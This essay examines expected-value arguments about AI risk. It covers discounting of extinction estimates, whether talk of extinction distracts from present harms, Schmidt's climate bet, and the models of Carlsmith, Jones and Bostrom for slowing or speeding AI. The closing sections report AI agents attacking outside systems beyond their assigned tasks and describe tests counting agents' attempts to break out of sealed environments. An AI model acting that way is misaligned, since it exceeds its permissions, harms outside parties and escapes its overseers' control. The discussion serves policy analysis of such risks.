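Removing a fraction f of this century's risk lowers the probability of extinction this century by f × r. The expected gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v. Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

On Kosonen's assumptions, v is about 14 billion. If r is 20%, the expected future contains about 69 billion people, roughly one two-thousandth of 140 trillion. Her $10,000 would then save about seven lives, which is still more than it would save if spent on malaria nets. But on her estimates, spending the same money on pandemic prevention or asteroid detection would now save far fewer lives than the nets. People who are pessimistic about every century therefore have less reason to treat this one as overwhelmingly important.

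The expected number of future people becomes very large again if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, the number would be about 137 trillion. Some people hope that advanced AI would make humanity safe in this way. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that it would, and this claim is harder to check than any of the forecasts for 2100.

He also objects that people confuse lowering the risk in one century with lowering it over the whole future. Bostrom argued in 2013 that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving 100 million lives, since at least ten quadrillion people could live if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years. But humanity would have to survive all ten million centuries for that many people to live. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, it would need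 an average risk below about 2 in a million per century, which a programme that makes only this century safer can't achieve.

Thorstad also objects that these calculations assume people will fill the available space. Birth rates have fallen in most countries, and a population that shrinks for long enough will leave far fewer descendants than the Earth could support. His objections don't affect the comparison with malaria nets in the table above, which counts only people already alive.

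## Do speculative estimates crowd out known costs?

Even if a funder counts only people alive today, whether AI safety beats malaria nets depends on one guess about what share of the risk $1 billion would remove. Critics think this is typical. They say that when a calculation combines a large guess with a small measured quantity, the guess determines the result, which then influences where attention and money go and what laws are passed.

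On the funder's best estimate, programme S would save 9,000 more lives than programme K. If the funder raises its estimate for S tenfold, the lead grows to 99,000, and if it lowers the estimate tenfold, the lead disappears. But if an audit found that K saves 900 or 1,100 lives, the lead would change by only 100. On the funder's best estimate for S, K would have to save ten times as many lives as its record shows for the audit to change the choice. So the funder has little reason to study K carefully, and K's advocates can't win by producing better evidence.

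None of this shows that the guess is wrong, since the largest term contributes the most to any sum, even when every term has been measured. The crowding-out charge also requires that the guess has more influence than its evidence warrants, a problem Bayesian correction tries to fix, and that the money or attention it attracts would otherwise have gone to known costs. The second claim is causal, so people can look for evidence of it.

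### Extinction and present harms

The best-known form of the charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and bad conditions for the workers who label training data. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes the headline of a 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." The same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), arguing that people trying to build AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability for harm to marginalised groups.

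Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from known harms often also think the catastrophe is very unlikely, but the two complaints need different evidence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) re-examines the reasoning that leads from an intelligence explosion to a superintelligence that kills people. If a step in that reasoning is wrong, the estimate for S is too high, whether or not anyone has been distracted. Talk of extinction could still take up time that legislators would have spent on discrimination, even if every step is right.

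*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument premise by premise. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distracts people from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did increase investment, that wouldn't necessarily make anyone ignore present harms, and companies worry about those harms because such harms damage their brands. Another version concerns technology executives, whom the debate has made more prominent. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. This seems the most plausible way the debate could cause distraction, though an executive could use almost any topic to do the same.

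### Five headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to a group. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large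 the impact would be if they happened.

The table shows the main effects of the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
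| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
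| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm was more likely.

In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, and the result only just missed the usual 0.05 threshold. It didn't recur in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category. The third study's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, so they are still compatible with a small distraction effect, a true fall of up to 0.18. Hoes and Gilardi report in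 their results that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than their title makes.

Hoes and Gilardi's finding does not prove that the distraction claim is false, although the post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats it as proof. A participant can rate every danger ten out of ten without taking a point from discrimination to give one to extinction, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose which danger to address. Some of their studies also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but they judged the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Their participants had also just read five headlines, but an official may hear about extinction every week for years.

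In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that long-term risks distract individuals from present ones, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

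### Newspapers, budgets and laws

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news coverage in 27 countries, none of them in Latin America, and found that existential risks made up a small but not entirely insignificant part of reporting on AI. This makes it unlikely that stories about extinction have pushed other risks out of the news. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) add that campaigns built on extinction haven't produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who fear extinction may have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

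A few dozen officials have more influence over a law than millions of readers do, though, and they may not react as the public does. To find out whether fear of extinction changed their decisions, someone would have to compare those decisions with the ones they would have made without it. The funder has the same difficulty in checking S. A law can also deal with both kinds of danger. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has rules for software that sorts job applicants and rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

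Budget shares can mislead, even though budgets look easier to check because foundations publish their grants. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million a year, 10% of it on AI safety. A new donor then doubles the budget, and AI safety's share rises to 30%. The share for everything else falls from 90% to 70%, but the amount rises from $90 million to $140 million. Whether AI safety crowded anything out depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. It did if she would have given all of it to malaria prevention, but not if she gave only because she fears AI.

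Hopes for AI attract far more money than fears of it. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) puts global investment in data centres at $565 billion in 2025, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. Most investors presumably want revenue from customers, but some of the industry's best-known people defend its costs by pointing to problems that AI might one day solve.

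### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave the clearest example on 1 October 2024, at an energy summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project. He funds that think tank, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. Asked whether AI's energy demand was compatible with climate goals, he replied that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because people aren't organised to do it. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* reports that he acknowledged the energy demand would be a problem but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI.

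His first step wrongly makes the known harm from extra emissions seem negligible. Even if the world will miss its climate targets whatever happens, every extra tonne adds to the damage, because missing a target by a lot is worse than missing it by a little.

The second step is a bet, and one can work out the odds it needs. The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035. In slides on the same subject, the IEA (2025) equates 500 million tonnes with 1.5% of all energy emissions, which implies a total of about 33,000 million. Suppose advanced AI has some chance of having eliminated all of those emissions by then:

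- At a 10% chance, the expected saving is 3,300 million tonnes a year, more than nine times what data centres emit.
- At 1%, it is 330 million, about the same as they emit.
- At 0.1%, it is 33 million, less than a tenth of what they emit.

As with S, a tenfold change in the guess changes the answer, and Schmidt gave no figure. These sums also favour his argument. They compare emissions and savings in a single year, although data centres are already emitting and the carbon dioxide stays in the air. They also assume that restricting data centres would remove any chance of a solution, when it might only reduce that chance slightly or delay the solution. However, not all data centres run AI, so the emissions he had to defend are smaller than 350 million tonnes.

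He also offered only two options, to constrain AI or to bet on it, but a government could allow the data centres and require cleaner electricity. Biswas reports in *US, China lead AI expansion* that the IEA expects coal to supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres by 2030, and gas to supply about 60% in the United States, while renewables supply nearly 70% of data-centre electricity in the European Union. Those differences come from energy systems and policy, not from how likely AI is to solve climate change.

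### Measured, modelled and guessed

People who argue about AI and the climate often put figures of very different quality side by side. The table sorts the main ones. The IEA's figures come mostly from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of its April 2026 report. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, and an exajoule (EJ) is about 278 TWh.

| Quantity | Figure | What it rests on |
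|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres in 2025 | 485 TWh | Measurement, with gaps |
| Electricity they will use in 2030 | 950 to 1,000 TWh | Model |
| Their emissions in 2035 | About 350 million tonnes | Model |
| Energy that known uses of AI could save by 2035 | Over 13 EJ, or 3% of the world's final consumption | Model, if barriers to uptake fall |
| Extra energy demand in 2035 if AI speeds up economic growth | 1% to 4% | Model |
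| Chance that a future AI solves climate change | None given | Guess |

Even the first figure is partly an estimate, because technology companies disclose too little about their energy use. The IEA is asking them to report it more systematically. Still, data centres' electricity use is clearly rising. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that it grew by 17% that year, while global electricity demand grew by 3%. The higher figure for 2030 comes from the IEA's newer *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which attributes about three-quarters of the increase to AI. Biswas reports that the same outlook projects that data-centre emissions will rise by 70% by 2030.

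The modelled saving gives Schmidt some support. If the energy saved is about as carbon-intensive as the average, saving 3% of the world's consumption would avoid roughly 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about three times what data centres would emit. Achieving just over a third of the potential saving would then offset AI's emissions.

But the savings depend on factories and grid operators adopting AI. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is struggling to adopt it, while technology firms spend billions on data centres. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper, would also cancel some of the savings. And if AI speeds up growth as much as the IEA's highest case assumes,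 the 4% of extra demand would more than cancel the 3% saving.

The modelled saving of 13 EJ comes from well-documented uses of AI, such as running industrial processes more efficiently, and does not depend on building AGI. Someone who cites it to defend the cost of pursuing AGI is using the benefits of a different technology to justify a guess about AGI.

The people who pay are not always those who would benefit. The IEA warns that data centres could raise electricity prices in some places if governments don't manage them well, and communities are already resisting new ones. An expected-value calculation would combine a family's higher bill with the gains of someone living in 2050 into a single total, which doesn't show who pays and who benefits. A large enough guess about those gains can make the total positive however high the bill goes. The family may reasonably ask to be compensated now,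 since they bear a certain cost for an uncertain benefit.

### A budget for each outlook

A funder can keep a speculative estimate from determining its whole budget by dividing the money in advance. It might give half to people who want measured results and half to people who accept speculative arguments, and let each group decide how to spend its share. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded, calls this approach worldview diversification. If an adviser then multiplies the estimate for S by ten, S may receive more of the speculative half, but K's half is unaffected.

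The funder pays for this in expected value. Suppose, contrary to the original example, that it can split its budget between K and S, and that half the money achieves half the effect:

| True reduction in probability from S | All on K | Half on each | All on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (the estimate) | 1,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
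| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50,500 | 100,000 |

On the best estimate, an even split saves 4,500 fewer lives than spending everything on S, but it guarantees 500 lives saved even if the guess is wrong. The usual reasons for dividing money don't justify giving up so many expected lives for that guarantee.

One such reason is that the first grants to a programme often do the most good. Suppose each programme's effect grows with the square root of what the funder spends on it, so that a quarter of the money achieves half the effect. If a is the share of the budget that goes to K, the two programmes together save

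1,000√a + 10,000√(1 − a)

This is greatest when a is 1/101, so K should get about 1% of the budget. Minimizing the greatest possible regret gives nearly the same answer, exactly 1%, if effects are proportional to spending and the true reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 1 in 10,000.

An even split makes more sense when the disagreement is about values. Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about how much a person who may be born in a thousand years counts, or whether we owe more to people we can identify. No measurement would settle that, and there may be no common scale for adding up both views. Splitting the budget is then more like a compromise between two people than an attempt to maximise one total. This reason for splitting is weaker for K and S, because both save lives and the example counts all lives equally.

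Diversification also shifts part of the argument to how large each share should be and which causes belong in it. A funder who is very impressed by the guess can give the speculative side 90%. Work on making present AI systems obey their instructions could come out of either budget. Within the speculative budget, the money still goes to the cause with the largest guess.

### What the record leaves out

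People who fear catastrophe can answer this criticism by arguing that counting only what we can measure is also a bias. *Nature*'s editorial contrasted narratives about existential risk with serious discussion of "actual risks". But a risk is something that may happen, so a bridge with a cracked support is an actual risk even while it is still standing.

Rare disasters show how a record can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and kills a million people when it does. It kills 10,000 people a year on average. The chance of getting through twenty years without one is

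0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

So in about four out of five such periods, a ministry that counts only recorded deaths will put the toll at zero and rank the danger below a hazard that reliably kills 1,000 people a year. If one disaster occurs, the ministry will record 50,000 deaths a year and may overreact, even though the danger has not changed. Neglected risks look small until they occur, and a programme that prevents them makes them look even smaller, because it keeps the record at zero.

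This means that zero is also an estimate, and often a bad one, but it doesn't justify making up a figure. The ministry could support its 1% for floods or earthquakes with geology and older records, and nobody has such evidence for an AI catastrophe.

A rule that counts only measured costs would hurt many of the causes that defenders of present concerns support, which is another reason for them to be wary of it. A data centre's owner knows precisely how much electricity it uses, but a woman denied a loan by a biased program may never learn why, so her loss won't appear in any total. Surveillance can make people afraid to attend a protest, and nobody counts those who stay at home. We know that such harms exist, but any figure for their size is partly a guess.

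The same is true of the climate cost that Schmidt dismissed. Engineers can measure the carbon dioxide leaving a power station, but most of the damage is decades away, and economists estimate it with models that give different answers about how badly warming will hurt growth. A critic who counted only measured costs would have to leave out most of that damage.

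## Do the expected-value arguments for slowing, speeding and safeguarding AI survive?

A government that counted only measured costs couldn't decide how fast AI should develop, because there is no data on the deaths that advanced AI might cause or prevent. People have used expected value to argue for spending heavily on safeguards, for building advanced AI sooner, and for slowing it down. Each argument has some premises that are measured, some that are testable soon (events in the next few years could count against them), and some that nobody can check. The measured premises can make an argument look solid even when its conclusion depends on one that nobody can check.

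### Six steps to 5%

People who make these arguments need some idea of how likely an AI catastrophe is. The best-known attempt to build that probability from parts is Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 2021. He divided the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

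For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates later asked 42 people who follow the subject about similar steps. Of these, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey covered the risk once somebody has invented AGI, so it left out the first step. It also added a step to exclude deliberate misuse.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Average in Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
| People can build sufficiently capable AI by 2070 | 65% | Assumed |
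| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | Not a step | 62.5% |
| The AI gets into situations where it can do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 57.0% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
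| All steps multiplied | 5% | 18.7% |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%, and Bates couldn't find an account of which steps had changed. Small changes could explain the increase. Raising the 65% steps to 75%, the 80% step to 92% and the 40% steps to 46%, while leaving the last step alone, doubles the result. Hardly anyone can tell a 40% chance from a 46% chance for events like these, so a product of six such judgements could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

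Some critics think that long chains like this one understate the risk, as Nate Silver's chain understated Trump's chance of the nomination. It is hard to judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Someone judging the fifth step has to imagine a world in which unsafe systems can already do great damage, so safeguards there are evidently working badly. People also hesitate to say 99%, and six steps at 90% each come to only 53%. But a chain can overstate the risk if it leaves out a step at which somebody could have intervened.

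Bates also asked survey respondents directly for the probability of the whole catastrophe, which allows a rough check. The average direct answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. For self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question into steps therefore lowered the estimate by about a fifth to a quarter, which fits the critics' charge. But the effect is small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and the survey's 18.7%, and Bates considers the direct and multiplied figures roughly consistent.

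Bates draws the opposite conclusion from the critics and puts the best estimate of the risk at about 1.6%. Bates argues that averages mislead when people are very unsure about each step. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each one is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5³, or 12.5%. But the risk is 72.9% if all three steps have the high probability, which happens one time in eight, and 8.1% or less otherwise. By the same reasoning, Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

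That may be true, but expected value depends on the average, as it did when the funder used a log-normal prior for S. If the catastrophe in this example would kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths is 125 million, most of them from the one case in eight that a typical figure leaves out. Bates's point matters more if research can show which kind of world we are in, and Bates recommends spending much more on that research. Bates also thinks that most safety work that was cost-effective before this correction would remain so.

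The example also assumes that the three steps are unrelated. If their probabilities are instead all high together or all low together, the average risk is (72.9% + 0.1%)/2, or 36.5%. The expected number of deaths is then almost three times as large, even though the uncertainty about each step is the same. Nobody has a record that shows how closely the steps are related.

### What a 1% risk is worth

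The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from an assumed probability instead of building one. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, supposes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next decade or so. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost. At that rate, removing the whole risk would be worth

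0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

Output per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so this is more than a year's GDP. Spread over ten to twenty years, it comes to 6% to 12% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

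The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should make the case for preventing catastrophes without relying on such weight. An argument based on all future people would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which a democratic government can't ask for. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than governments do.

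The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the risk entirely. To decide how much to spend, one has to know how much risk the money would remove. Jones's assumption about this can be written as

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)ᵍ

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and g is the amount spent, measured in years of GDP. The last unknown, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

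| Premise | Jones's baseline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Value of avoiding a small risk of death | $10 million per life | Measured for everyday risks |
| Risk without spending (δ) | 1% | Uncheckable |
| Time until the danger comes | 10 years | Partly testable soon |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | Uncheckable |
| Share of that removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | Uncheckable |

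With these figures, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives a best amount between 5.9% and 29.5%, with the highest coming from also counting one future generation as large as the present one. He also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in 33.1%.

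Most of this depends on ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. The baseline value is 50%. With the other assumptions at baseline, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero if ξ is below about 15%. The simulations treat all values of ξ from 0 to 99% as equally likely, so ξ rarely falls below 15%. If belief is instead spread evenly over powers of ten, from 1 in 10,000 to 1, ξ falls below 15% about four times in five. As with the cube factory, there are no data that favour either way of spreading belief.

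The baseline also seems inconsistent with the $10 million value of a life. The removable risk is half a percentage point, and spending one year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, would remove half of it. That lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000. The recommended 15.8% a year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000. The March 2025 version appears to count the benefits of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. With the full cost counted, even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend at baseline is zero. Spending would start to pay only if a year's GDP could eliminate about 80% of the removable risk. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still says that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered.

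A more modest argument for safeguards still holds after this correction. Jones's formula assumes that the first billion dollars of safety work is hardly more effective than the thousandth, but researchers may be able to do the cheapest and most useful work first. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance that they all die by about 1 in 3.4 million. If the risk is 1%, the spending has to remove about 0.003% of that risk. Jones's baseline implies that $1 billion would remove only 0.0012%, while Kosonen assumed 1% in her comparison with malaria nets, over 800 times as much. At a hundredth of Kosonen's figure, the benefit would still be about three times the cost.

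So there is a reasonable case for spending billions of dollars, but a much weaker one for trillions. The evidence for spending billions can also improve. Researchers can test whether a safety method makes AI agents disobey their instructions less often, though they still have to guess how much that lowers the risk of extinction. In an article by Gilson (2026), Jones says he can't say exactly what the right number is.

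### The cost of waiting

People who want to speed up AI can also base their argument on the lives it could save. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligent AI might cure. He compares building it to having a risky operation for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His calculation includes only people who are already alive.

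In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they have 1,400, which is roughly how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Let x be the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as x is below 97%.

The deaths are measured, but the 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. The highest acceptable risk would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, and 11% if it added five. New drugs will soon provide some evidence about what AI can do for medicine, but they won't show whether a machine that nobody has built could stop ageing.

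Bostrom's other models let people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Under the simplest of these models, it is best to wait about nine years and go ahead when the risk reaches 19%. If the risk started below that, it would be best to go ahead at once. If each later year of life is valued 3% less than the one before, the threshold falls only to about 15%. Most people would probably think a 15% chance of killing everyone is far too high. If so, they have to reject one of his assumptions, such as the centuries of extra life or the decision to leave out future generations.

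Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready for release, so he favours developing that system quickly and then pausing for a few months to a few years. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter expects people to cite the calculation in support of acceleration even though it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that the paper examines one component of a fuller moral view and isn't his overall position. In his introduction to the forum version, Bostrom also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

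The argument doesn't need 1,400-year lives. Suppose 60 million people die each year, and there is a 50% chance that AGI would prevent a third of those deaths. The expected cost of delaying AGI by a year is

0.5 × ⅓ × 60 million = 10 million lives

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, and 10 million is about 0.12% of them. So if we count only those people, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If we count years of life instead, and assume that each person AGI saved would live ten more years while each person would lose 40 to extinction, the threshold falls to about 0.03 percentage points.

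The 60 million is measured, but the 50%, the third and any estimate of how much a year's delay would lower the risk are guesses. Suppose an advocate of delay claims that a year's delay would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, saving an expected 41 million lives. The next table shows the effect of discounting one guess but not the other.

| Discount | Expected lives lost by waiting | Expected lives saved by waiting | Better choice |
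|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 41 million | Wait |
| 90% off the benefit of delay | 10 million | 4.1 million | Don't wait |
| 90% off the benefit of AGI | 1 million | 41 million | Wait |
| 90% off both | 1 million | 4.1 million | Wait |

As with shrinkage, both guesses need a discount, but the discounts can differ because one guess may have better evidence than the other.

The threshold also depends on how many of the cures require AGI. If less dangerous AI could prevent half of those deaths, delaying AGI would result in 5 million extra deaths a year, and the threshold would fall to 0.06 percentage points. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough without AGI could justify waiting considerably longer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends an earlier model by Jones in which relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. The extension similarly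 finds that allowing for economic growth without advanced AI weakens the case for taking those risks.

A delay might also fail to lower the risk, or even raise it. Bostrom warns that development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and that chips could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances much more suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and people would then never get the cures. Whether delay helps at all therefore depends on how governments or companies carry it out.

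### Pacing and pausing

The best-known recent call for a slowdown is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by the head of a company that builds advanced AI. It says that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, but it doesn't ask anyone to stop training models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants independent evaluators working permanently inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that includes authoritarian states.

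| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| AI is helping to build its successors and speeding up progress | Partly measured |
| AI agents have carried out attacks beyond their assigned task | Observed |
| Within six to twelve months, such agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Testable soon |
| Other companies and countries would slow down too | Testable soon |
| An extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk | Uncheckable |

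The premise about damage is hard to test because Amodei says only that agents could do this much harm, so a year without such harm wouldn't prove him wrong. The last premise matters most. Amodei doesn't put a number on it, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he says the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. But a policy's effect on the risk is harder to estimate than the risk itself, as the funder found with S.

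The loss from delay calculated above gives a rough idea of how much a year's delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. If that risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters of 2022 thought, the delay would have to remove about a third of it. At the AI experts' 3%, it would have to remove 4% of the risk, and at the 20% favoured by the concerned group of 2023, whose figure also covered catastrophes short of extinction, only 0.6%. So people who put the risk at 3% or more can support a year's delay without believing that it would "greatly" reduce the risk, while those who put it at 0.38% need to believe something close to that.

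Amodei's optimism about medicine makes his case for slowing down harder to defend. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AGI were certain to prevent a third of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. To be justified, the delay would have to remove twice as much of the risk as it would if AGI had only an even chance of preventing those deaths.

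It is already doubtful that others would slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei, but Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump refused and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". If only the most careful companies slow down, they gain less time for safety research before somebody else builds a dangerous system. Alberto also describes readers who see Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public, and others who think the only answer is to stop the technology entirely. A commercial motive is a good reason to check Amodei's factual claims, but it isn't evidence of what a delay would achieve. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi, who wants more caution, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

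Employees of AI companies had made a similar appeal in July, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the signatories mostly want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents want, but fear it will otherwise progress far faster. Daniel Eth, whom the post quotes, compares a pause to braking, and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour. Some of this dispute is about how fast AI will improve if nobody intervenes, and the next few years should help settle that question. If the signatories are right about it, slowing down would also sacrifice less than it seems, because cures would still arrive about as soon as their opponents expect.

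OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training and testing in 2026 after their agents had attacked outside systems. A company can justify such a pause without estimating the chance of extinction. Suppose the pause costs $1 billion, and a larger attack would do $200 billion of damage, the low end of Amodei's "hundreds of billions". The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than half a percentage point. Engineers can run the same agents a thousand times in a sealed environment, before and after a fix, and count how often they try to break out. If the number falls from 20 to 2, they have evidence of a real improvement. They would still have to guess how often an attempted break-out leads to serious damage, but they could start from the record of past incidents and update their estimate after each new one.

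Pausing after a visible failure doesn't help if the first failure is an existential catastrophe. Humanity couldn't learn from such a failure, as Grey and Segerie note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Tests before release can reveal some dangers earlier, but a dangerous system may pass them. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its true chance of causing a catastrophe. A system whose chance stayed at 20% would pass three tests in a row about half the time. So a company whose system has passed every test still has to judge how much danger the tests could have missed, and it has no record to consult if the system is more capable than any before it.
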